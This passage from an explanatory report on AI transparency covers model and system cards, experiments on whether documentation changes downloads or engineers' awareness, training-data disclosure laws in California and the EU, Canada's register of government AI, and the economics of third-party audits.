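Popular cards contained more runnable code and more links to papers and GitHub projects, which help a user get a model working. None of the features measured warnings, so it is unclear whether popular cards also contained more of those. Wu and colleagues separately checked 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. They did not check unpopular cards for comparison.

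### System cards for products and agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish system cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains that a model card describes a single model, whereas a system card also covers the data and the finished product, because many risks arise only when these are combined. The difference matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or using websites. An agent's behaviour depends on what its developer lets it control, and tests of the underlying model may not show how the agent will use that access.

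*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the documentation of 30 agents. For seven, the developers had published system cards covering catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Only four had a card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index found documentation of third-party testing for three agents. Nine had capability scores, but often no safety results. Companies selling agents to businesses mostly treated safety as a matter of legal compliance and data security.

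Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety fields. It was also among the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. Researchers and journalists look harder at well-known products, so these incidents or concerns do not mean that its documentation is misleading. The uneven scrutiny also makes incident counts a poor way to find out whether documentation improves safety.

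### An experiment with 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model gets a better card. They selected 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A team member who worked for Hugging Face wrote the new cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later.

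The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload. As controls, they sampled 92 similar models that kept their poor documentation.

The team used difference-in-differences, as Habibi did for the release of LLaMA. They first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the upload. Every model then starts at about 1, which prevents a few very popular models from deciding the result. The equation is:

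Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y stands for a model's adjusted downloads. T is 1 for models with a new card and 0 for controls, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. Filling in the zeros and ones gives the average for each group:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | β₀ | β₀ + β₂ | β₂ |
| New card | β₀ + β₁ | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ | β₂ + β₃ |

Subtracting the controls' change from that of the models with new cards leaves β₃, the estimated effect of the cards.

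Suppose two models get new cards. One goes from 1,000 downloads a week to 1,300, and the other from 100 to 110. Their adjusted downloads rise from 1 to 1.3 and 1.1, or 1.2 on average. Over the same weeks, the controls' adjusted downloads rise from 1 to 1.05. The estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, or 15% of earlier downloads, assuming both groups would have grown equally without the new cards.

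The two real batches gave very different results:

| | First batch (26 models) | Second batch (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Change with a new card | +2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) |
| Change among controls | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) | No significant change (p = 0.30) |
| Estimated effect (β₃) | −0.2 percentage points (p about 0.9) | Significant increase (p = 0.01) |

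A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cards had no effect. The first batch's p-value is a rough calculation from the two confidence intervals. The 29% in the second batch is the total growth of the models with new cards, so the effect of the cards is that figure minus the change in the controls.

Liang and colleagues describe the overall result as a moderate increase, which is generous because the larger batch shows no effect and its confidence interval is only a fifth as wide. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in that batch, but the holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday slump should also have lowered downloads among the controls, but in the first batch these rose slightly.

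Liang and colleagues chose the controls at random from models that met the same conditions, but they do not report choosing at random which models would get new cards. If they preferred models that were easy to document, such as those with a published paper, these might have grown faster anyway. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that users understood the models better, trusted them for good reasons or used them safely. A page with 600 words may get more downloads simply because it turns up in more searches. A good card should also prevent some downloads by showing people that a model doesn't suit their needs. For example, a children's hospital might look elsewhere after learning from a card that the developers tested an X-ray model only on adults. A better measure would be how often people use a model for something it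 cannot safely do, but tracking this requires looking at what they build with it.

### Prompting developers to write about ethics

After surveying 132 documents, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool to encourage better documentation. It works inside a computational notebook, where data scientists write and run code. The sections of a model card appear beside the code, with short explanations and links to good examples. The tool points out empty sections before the user exports the card and helps users find the code that each section describes.

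To test the tool, the team recruited 16 people who had shared at least one model before, and randomly gave it to eight of them. All 16 learned about model cards beforehand. Each received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted it on the software library, the training settings and the description of the data. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation.

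Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, for example that the model used data on race and ethnicity, and none of the other eight did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the tool made no difference and three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would end up in the DocML group one time in ten. DocML did not help people find mistakes. Its users corrected 9 of the 24 contradictions in their cards, and the others corrected 10.

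DocML did keep the documentation more consistent. Six of the eight people without it changed the card but left the old text in the notebook, whereas only two of the eight with it had such mismatches. Much of this improvement is automatic, because DocML stores the card in the notebook itself.

The experiment does not show whether such prompts work during ordinary work, when nobody has just explained model cards to the developer. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge this and would have preferred to observe people over a longer period. They compared what participants wrote, so the results also do not show whether anyone who wrote about race built a fairer model.

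Interviews at a large technology company suggest that good questions may not be enough to make developers reflect. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers had 14 practitioners answer questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although responsible AI was a main reason for asking them. They wanted documentation to fit into the tools they already used and to be automatic wherever possible. The drawback of automation is that developers can publish text without thinking about it, as with the automatic text in the environmental sections on Hugging Face.

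### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

A datasheet may help its readers even if writing it taught the author nothing. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this on 23 machine learning engineers. Each received a fictional assignment from a jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on its shop cameras and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs to consider as training data. Boyd had selected these so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, which could make the system less accurate for everyone else.

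Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet for the photographs. All the engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned how to proceed, without knowing that the study was about ethics. An interviewer then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical issue before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). The gap is large, but the groups were small. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur about 15% of the time.

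Four of the seven engineers raised their first concern while reading the datasheet, which states that most users of the source website are white men and that the people in the photographs may not have agreed to their publication. To some extent, these engineers were repeating a warning they had just read. Datasheets are meant to pass on such warnings, but they can do so only if the author discloses the problem. Boyd wrote this one for the experiment, and authors outside an experiment may disclose less, as the scarcity of ethical discussion in model cards suggests.

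One engineer dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant until reaching the question of whether anyone had studied the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

Asking engineers directly about ethical issues may work as well as giving them a datasheet. All 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one ethical issue by the end of the interview, although five did so only when asked directly. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and Boyd notes that race and policing may have been on participants' minds. That could have made engineers in both groups more alert to ethical issues and narrowed the gap between the groups' results.

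Boyd also writes in the summary that engineers with datasheets noticed issues earlier. This is true in that more of them noticed issues before the interview. Boyd considered the exact moment of recognition too unclear to report as a measure, because some participants called facial recognition "scary" long before they explained why.

Another engineer found the datasheet's existence somewhat reassuring, assuming that someone had already discussed the concerns about the data. The engineer still read it critically, but a less careful reader might not have.

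*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 40 people read news articles that a chatbot had edited or largely written. The analysis covered 34 of them, leaving out six who had overlooked a disclosure. Everyone first read articles that did not disclose the use of AI, then articles with either a one-line or a detailed disclosure. Average trust in lifestyle articles was 9.9 out of 15 without a disclosure, 10.2 with one line and 9.2 with the details, while trust in political articles barely changed. The share of people willing to subscribe was 50% without a disclosure and 28% with a detailed one, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Although the detailed disclosure did poorly on these measures, its readers checked sources more often than they had without a disclosure, and about two thirds of all participants said they would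 prefer the detailed version. People who learn that a chatbot wrote most of an article may have good reason to trust it less. Transparency should help readers trust reliable articles and doubt unreliable ones, and an average trust score does not measure whether it does.

### From reading to acting

Noticing a problem helps only if someone then chooses a different model or changes a product. Boyd's participants made too few decisions during their sessions to compare the groups. A datasheet can also draw attention to a problem without giving an engineer a good solution. The engineers who suggested ways to fix the unbalanced photographs agreed on little. Some wanted the data to match the shop's customers, others wanted equal numbers of people from every group, and two considered darkening the skin in existing pictures.

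For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), researchers asked people to think aloud while they explored an ordinary model card and then an interactive one. This is a good way to learn what readers want from a card, but it cannot show whether either card leads to better choices, because participants did not have to choose a model.

*RiskRAG* (2025) comes closer to testing choices. It presents a program that writes risk reports using the cards of similar models and a public database of incidents in which AI caused harm. Its designers checked the reports for ten of the most downloaded models and found that most of the suggested risks were relevant and missing from the original card. For example, the card for one of Google's language models mentioned biased training data and harmful output, and the program added risks such as misinformation and unsupported languages. The designers also ran a user study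 on selecting a model for a particular purpose, comparing these reports with the risk sections of ordinary cards. The study can show which of the two is better, but it doesn't test whether an ordinary card is better than none.

Experiments have tested whether a prompt changes what developers write, whether a model card changes downloads, and whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice. The samples were small, and the results range from mildly encouraging to contradictory. None of the experiments tested whether a document led a regulator to ask a question, led to a product being corrected, or prevented an injury, which are the outcomes that would show effects on accountability and safety.

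Larger trials are feasible. With about 40 engineers in each group, Boyd's experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one it found. Hugging Face could ask a random half of developers to describe their model's limitations before publishing it. Reviewers who did not know which developers had been asked could then examine public projects built on the models and count how many used a model for something it does badly.

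## Disclosure laws and public registers

AI developers rarely face legal consequences for leaving a model card blank, but California and the European Union (EU) now require them to publish information about their training data. Lawmakers in both places have stated the purpose of this information. A committee of the California legislature argued that people cannot make informed purchases without knowing what data went into an AI product. The EU wants copyright holders and others to be able to enforce their rights. Anyone can therefore compare what companies have published with what lawmakers hoped it would achieve.

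*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) describes three ways such laws fall short. A specification gap exists when the information a law requires cannot serve the law's purpose. An enforcement gap exists when nobody makes companies publish the information or checks that it is true. An impact gap exists when the information is adequate and accurate, but nobody acts differently because of it. These gaps need different remedies, since more inspectors would not fix a law that requires the wrong information. Shen and colleagues base their argument on the text of the laws and research on older disclosure schemes, and do not measure the laws' effects.

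### Levels of data transparency

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into levels. At level 1 the developer only describes the data, and at level 2 it gives people some form of access to it.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: Dataset information | A description of the contents and how the developer processed them | The data include personal information, and the developer removed duplicates |
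| 1b: Supply-chain information | An account of where the data came from and on what terms | The developer licensed 40,000 books from two publishers |
| 2a: Membership access | A yes-or-no answer about one item | Yes, this web page is in the data |
| 2b: Subset access | Part of the data | A random sample of the documents |
| 2c: Full access | All the data | A complete copy to download or inspect |

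For training data, California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and the EU's AI Act mostly require descriptions rather than the data itself. A description can be enough for a customer who wants to avoid products that rely on underpaid data workers, because that customer needs information about the supply chain. But an auditor who wants to know whether the data represents a whole population needs a large random sample of the data, or all of it.

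Even full access may not show whether a model is biased. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give rare examples more weight during training.

### Can an author find out whether a company used her book?

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its chatbot on her novel. Under AB 2013, the company must state whether its datasets include copyrighted material and whether it bought or licensed them. Copyright arises as soon as someone writes something, so almost any large collection of text contains copyrighted work. She would therefore learn almost nothing about her own novel from a statement that the datasets include copyrighted material.

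Supply-chain information might give her a lead. If the company names her publisher as a source, she can ask the publisher. If it names a public collection of books, she can search the collection. If it mentions only "third-party data", she can go no further.

She needs membership access, which no current policy requires, according to Shen and colleagues. Even with that access, the company may have her novel only in translation or as long extracts in reviews, and someone would have to decide whether these count. A search for exact wording would also miss a badly scanned copy.

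Partial access helps a novelist find her book in a company's data only if the company samples that data suitably. If it publishes a random 1% of its documents and stores her novel as a single document, she has a 1% chance of finding it. If it instead splits its documents into passages, 300 of them from her novel, and samples each passage independently at the same rate, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Full access would let her check with certainty, but it would also make every other author's books in the data freely available.

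She could check the company's answer by asking the chatbot to continue a passage from the book. A word-for-word continuation would be a strong hint, but not proof, that the book was in the training data, since models can reproduce text they never saw in training by piecing together fragments. A failure to continue the passage would be even weaker evidence that the book wasn't used, because a model can learn from a book without ever repeating it, so somebody has to inspect the data to verify a "no".

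A novelist could plant a canary, a unique invented phrase, in her next novel. If a model later assigns that phrase a much higher probability than similar phrases, the company that built the model probably trained it on her text. Shen and colleagues are optimistic about this method but note that researchers still need to make canaries hard to remove.

Authors can learn more by suing, and a US court has allowed some to inspect OpenAI's training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in a case against Meta, the company listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, which the judge said "seems rather fanciful to me". Few authors can afford to sue just to find out whether they have a claim. If the courts decide that training on a book is lawful, a novelist who confirms that their book was used will still not be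 entitled to anything.

### What companies published under AB 2013

AB 2013 began as a more demanding bill. Opponents argued that its terms were vague, that compliance might not be technically feasible, and that it would expose trade secrets. In response, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", accepted ranges instead of exact sizes, and limited the duty to generative AI. The final law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, copyright, personal information, synthetic data and the dates of collection. It does not define "high-level", as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

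OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI writes that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, totaling "trillions of tokens". It adds that some of the data "may be protected by copyright" and some may include personal information. The summary addresses nearly all the topics in the law but names no datasets, so a novelist could not learn from it whether their books were used.

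Some answers are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI states that it first used its datasets in 2021, although it published GPT-2 in 2019. This is probably because AB 2013 covers only systems released since January 2022, but OpenAI does not explain the date.

Google's statement is similarly brief and covers services from advertising to its chatbot Gemini. Google states that some of its datasets include personal information, but on copyright it writes only that they "may include or reference" protected material. Anthropic's document is the most detailed of the three. Shen and colleagues report that the company attempts to address every topic in the law and gives some details of how it acquires and processes data. They judge that none of the three companies gives enough detail to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

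These early statements may have set the standard for other developers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what the largest companies would publish, and expected those developers to model their own disclosures on it.

The enforcement gap is also wide. Legislators did not assign AB 2013 to a particular agency. The state attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. How much of a threat that is depends on how a court counts. A single missing web page would cost $2,500, whereas one violation for each of a million users would cost $2.5 billion. The state's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

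Private individuals can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, which is difficult to show. Full disclosure can help copyright holders sue, so Shen and colleagues conclude that it may be rational for a company to ignore AB 2013 and risk the smaller penalty.

California also has a privacy law that lets people ask companies what personal information they hold. Researchers at two Californian universities sent such requests to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others. None of the replies addressed their question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

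### The EU's summaries of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a six-page form for the summary on July 24, 2025, and described it as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must describe public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data, and explain how they respect copyright holders' objections.

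The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, so the first year was an unintended test of a legal duty without penalties. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market.

Most large companies did not comply during that year. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a document about Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the official form, though Microsoft may not have intended it as a legal summary.

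The researchers broke the form into 242 small questions and marked each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to important questions. They combined the marks into a "transparency" score, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a "usefulness" score, which covers how easily people can obtain and understand the information.

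| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish project | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Small organisations can evidently fill in the form well, so rich companies can't easily argue that the form is impractical. Microsoft's document did badly because it left out whole sections and contained irrelevant answers. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

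The order of the middle group is less certain because, as in other scorecards, it depends on the weighting. A plain average of the usefulness scores across the form's sections would give Bielik 83% and SmolLM3 70%, reversing their published order.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored usefulness themselves and acknowledge that they did not test their method with copyright holders or regulators. They judged correctness from the documents, without inspecting the training data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it says it used only licensed data, and providers have to disclose little about such data. A photographer still could not tell from Bria's summary whether the training data includes her pictures.

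#### What changed when enforcement began

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Many summaries appeared shortly before or after that date. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary July 29 and its GPT-5.2 summary July 30. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers in July and found nothing on the official form from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. In August, the research group behind the quality assessment had 39 summaries and listed 20 as missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

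The timing suggests that the threat of fines made a difference, since neither the duty nor the form had changed. But companies had also had more time to prepare, and Google and OpenAI had told journalists in January that they were still working out the requirements. The three counts used different methods, so they do not give an exact rate of growth.

The lab counted a summary as missing if it could not find one. It found some only by accident, because companies had put them on obscure pages. Its list of missing summaries includes the one for IBM's Granite 4.1 Vision, even though IBM came first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can therefore rank highly on a voluntary scorecard and still leave a legally required document unpublished or hard to find.

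OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what the form adds to the California statement. OpenAI discloses that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and names three older models that helped generate synthetic data. It also names its web crawler, GPTBot, and says that it respects instructions not to collect a site's content for training. This helps website owners, who can now block GPTBot but cannot withdraw what OpenAI has already collected.

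The summary is less helpful about past use. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It was asked for the most relevant websites it had crawled, but it listed types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It also gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before OpenAI existed. In its California disclosure, it states that it began collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may simply reflect old pages that someone else had archived, but OpenAI does not explain it.

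The Commission does not plan to check every summary against the training data. It can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of scientists, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Its AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. No provider appears to have been fined over a training summary by early December.

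### Canada's register of government AI

Governments can also disclose their own use of AI. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of 409 AI systems at 42 of its more than 200 federal departments and agencies. It hoped the register would make the public service more efficient and help departments avoid duplicating each other's work.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry in the register to find out how far it covers the people and procedures around each system as well as the technology. About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. Departments built 43% themselves and obtained 38% from outside vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. About 44% were still in development. Several departments had adopted or adapted a chatbot from the broadcasting regulator, which is the kind of sharing the government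 wanted to encourage.

The register is much less informative about how officials use the systems. A quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret its output, how often it makes mistakes, or when an official may overrule it. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal information to help flag high-risk travellers and goods, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller who suspects she was stopped because of a false match cannot find out whether the officer had to act on it.

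Das and colleagues also could not find Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa and permit applications and that critics have questioned for years. It may be listed under another name, but that would not help an applicant who searches for Chinook by name.

Das and colleagues studied only the register, so these gaps do not mean that officials lack training or follow the systems blindly. Their classification of the entries also involved a good deal of interpretation. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning people can see a system without being able to challenge it. That is a fair description of the entries, but it is too early to say the same of the register's effects, because the researchers did not study whether journalists, members of parliament or other departments had used it.

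The register contains much of the information needed to avoid duplication. It has a specification gap for accountability, which the government could narrow by adding each system's known error rate, how much discretion the official has and how to appeal. Some of this information should already exist, because Canada requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. But Das and colleagues cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public assessment.

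### When does disclosure change behaviour?

Advocates of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues use the comparison as a warning. In 1994, US regulators tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

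Food is also much easier to check than AI. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure the vitamin C without the manufacturer's help, but it cannot determine from a finished language model what share of the training data the developer licensed.

Disclosure laws need more than accurate information to work. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that such policies often failed or backfired because of poor information and loopholes. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the book, disclosure works when it changes what people who use the information do, and companies then respond as the law intended.

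Disclosure helps users only if they understand the information. US home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which do little to protect them from predatory loans. Users also need an alternative. Shen and colleagues suspect that all models that write news well may depend on copyrighted text, in which case a customer who objects could not switch to one that doesn't. Customers have more choice in image generation, where Bria AI offers a model that it says it trained only on licensed data.

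Companies may also respond to disclosure laws in ways that make the disclosures less useful. When US law required food makers to declare sesame, an allergen, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because a company risks less by declaring too much sesame than too little. People with the allergy ended up with fewer foods they could trust. Google's phrase "may include" similarly covers the company if protected works turn up in the data, but doesn't help anyone choose between models.

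Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosure rules for journalists, researchers and campaign groups, who can interpret technical documents for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab plays this role in Europe. It contacted the four organisations whose summaries it had found in January, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time Blankvoort and colleagues wrote their paper. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to address them in its next summary. Disclosure did prompt a response in this case, but it came from the developer with the best scores, and the promised changes were to the summary rather than the training data.

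### Trade secrets and the case for starting small

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California in late 2025 to block AB 2013. It argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In its view, even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect, while consumers would gain nothing. California replies that the law asks only for high-level facts, that these help people compare products, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

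On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as Claims Journal reports in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force, and xAI has published a statement that names broad groups of sources.

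The statements published so far weaken both sides' arguments. OpenAI's 300 words of generalities would hardly help a rival copy its methods or a consumer compare products, so the law as companies now apply it poses little threat to trade secrets but is also of little use to consumers. A stricter law would be more useful to the public but would also strengthen xAI's case. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

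A company could disclose more about its training data and still protect legitimate secrets. If it let anyone ask whether an item was in the data, a competitor could submit millions of web addresses and reconstruct much of the list. To prevent this, the company could answer only verified copyright holders about their own works. It could also show the full data to a regulator in confidence, though the novelist would then have to trust the regulator to look for her book.

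Supporters of weak disclosure laws can argue that a modest first version establishes the duty, and that lawmakers can tighten it once companies are used to complying. The EU's experience provides some support for this. It began with a minimal form and no penalties, and far more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest next steps, including a central website for all summaries and more precise questions.

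Strengthening the law's requirements may be harder than strengthening its enforcement. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have gone further by letting copyright owners sue a developer that failed to notify them or give them a list of materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). The novelist wants this information, and companies have the same reasons to withhold it as they had when they opposed AB 2013.

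## Audits: what brings them about and what they change

A novelist or regulator who doubts a company's account of its training data needs someone to audit it. Paris and colleagues expect that including audits in a definition of openness would give developers an incentive to arrange them.

### Can a definition produce audits?

This incentive grows with the value of the label. A company that gains a public grant or an exemption from documentation duties by calling its model open will make some effort to keep the label. Someone who publishes models as a hobby will probably drop it and publish anyway.

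Even a developer that wants an audit cannot make outsiders interested in doing one. It can hire an auditor if it has the money, but the auditor then depends on it for work. Volunteers could not audit every model. Hugging Face hosts more than two million, and if a careful audit took two people two weeks, auditing each model once would take about 170,000 person-years. Most of these models need no audit because hardly anyone uses them. But a little-known model that a rural clinic relies on would have trouble attracting an auditor, so a definition that required audits would favour developers who are already rich or famous.

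A weak audit, such as an afternoon spent going through a checklist, would also satisfy the definition, and a developer who only wants the label has good reason to choose one. The definition could specify the auditor's qualifications, the access they must be given and the minimum tests, but someone would then have to enforce those rules.

Paris and colleagues recommend stating the release properties and the actions they allow alongside the effect, which partly addresses this problem. If a developer has published the weights and the test data but nobody audits the model, readers can see that the developer did its part. This is fairer to small projects, but it weakens the incentive to encourage audits, because a developer whose release counts as open on its properties alone loses nothing when no audit follows.

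A definition could require developers to make promises they can keep, such as giving auditors access, letting them publish, and answering each finding within 60 days. That would make audits easier to carry out, though someone would still have to pay for them.

### Who orders an audit, and when a developer agrees to one

A legislature, a customer or the developer can order an audit, or a researcher can start one without being asked. Whoever orders the audit usually decides what the auditor examines.

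In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

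Auditors also need access. Open weights let them test a model without permission, but they still need the developer's cooperation to read its training records or interview its staff. If the developer grants access by contract, the contract usually determines what the auditor may publish. Finally, someone with power over the developer, such as a regulator or a large customer, has to act on the result.

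A developer that is free to refuse gains by agreeing to an audit when

market access + reputation + avoided penalties > fees + cost of exposed faults

Suppose a company called Rowan sells a program that sorts job applications. Customers who insist on an audit would bring in $150,000 of profit, and the better reputation is worth another $20,000. The audit costs $80,000, including staff time. A thorough auditor has a 30% chance of exposing a fault that would cost Rowan $400,000 in repairs and lost sales, for an expected cost of $120,000. A lenient auditor has a 5% chance of exposing it. The fine for having no audit is $100,000, and Rowan's chance of having to pay it is 2% if the authorities rarely check and 40% if they check often.

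| | Thorough auditor, few checks | Thorough auditor, many checks | Lenient auditor, few checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Reputation | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Avoided penalties | $2,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Fees and staff time | −$80,000 | −$80,000 | −$80,000 |
| Expected cost of exposed faults | −$120,000 | −$120,000 | −$20,000 |
| **Net gain from agreeing** | **−$28,000** | **$10,000** | **$72,000** |

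Rowan would accept a thorough audit only if the authorities check often. But it would gain most from a lenient auditor, however often they check. A lawmaker who wants useful audits therefore has to control the choice of auditor as well as punish companies that aren't audited. The people whom Rowan's program wrongly rejects affect its decision only if their complaints cost it money.

If the company published the program's weights, researchers could find the fault without Rowan's consent, so the company would save less by refusing an audit. That would also give the company a reason not to publish the weights.

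### Why companies withhold information

Companies seldom admit to keeping something secret to avoid embarrassment. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this secrecy with an idea from economics. A principal, such as a homeowner, relies on an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and has his own interests. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that build or use decision-making software as its agents.

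These organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that people who know how a program scores them will "game" it to get results they do not deserve, or that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Either argument can be true. Gaming wastes effort and makes the scores less informative, and a company may invest less if rivals can copy its work. But a company with a careless or biased design can give the same reasons, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the law should not let companies decide for themselves whether to disclose.

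One proposal is to start with error rates, which reveal little about how a program works. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of suitable men and 30% of suitable women. Those two figures would not help an applicant cheat or a rival copy the program. Under the proposal, a gap this large would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company would have to rebut. The company could release more sensitive details to a limited audience or in stages.

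The figures can be hard to get, though. An employer learns how well the people it hired do their jobs but rarely finds out whether those it rejected would have done well, so it doesn't know how many suitable women its program turned away. Cofone and Strandburg also accept differences in the decisions themselves as a warning sign, and these are much easier to count. Their argument is theoretical, so it explains why a company might use secrecy to hide faults but not how often companies do.

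### Repeating an audit of face analysis

Some of the best evidence that audits change AI products comes from audits of programs that guess whether a face is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three such products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The researchers published the results with the companies' names.

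Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

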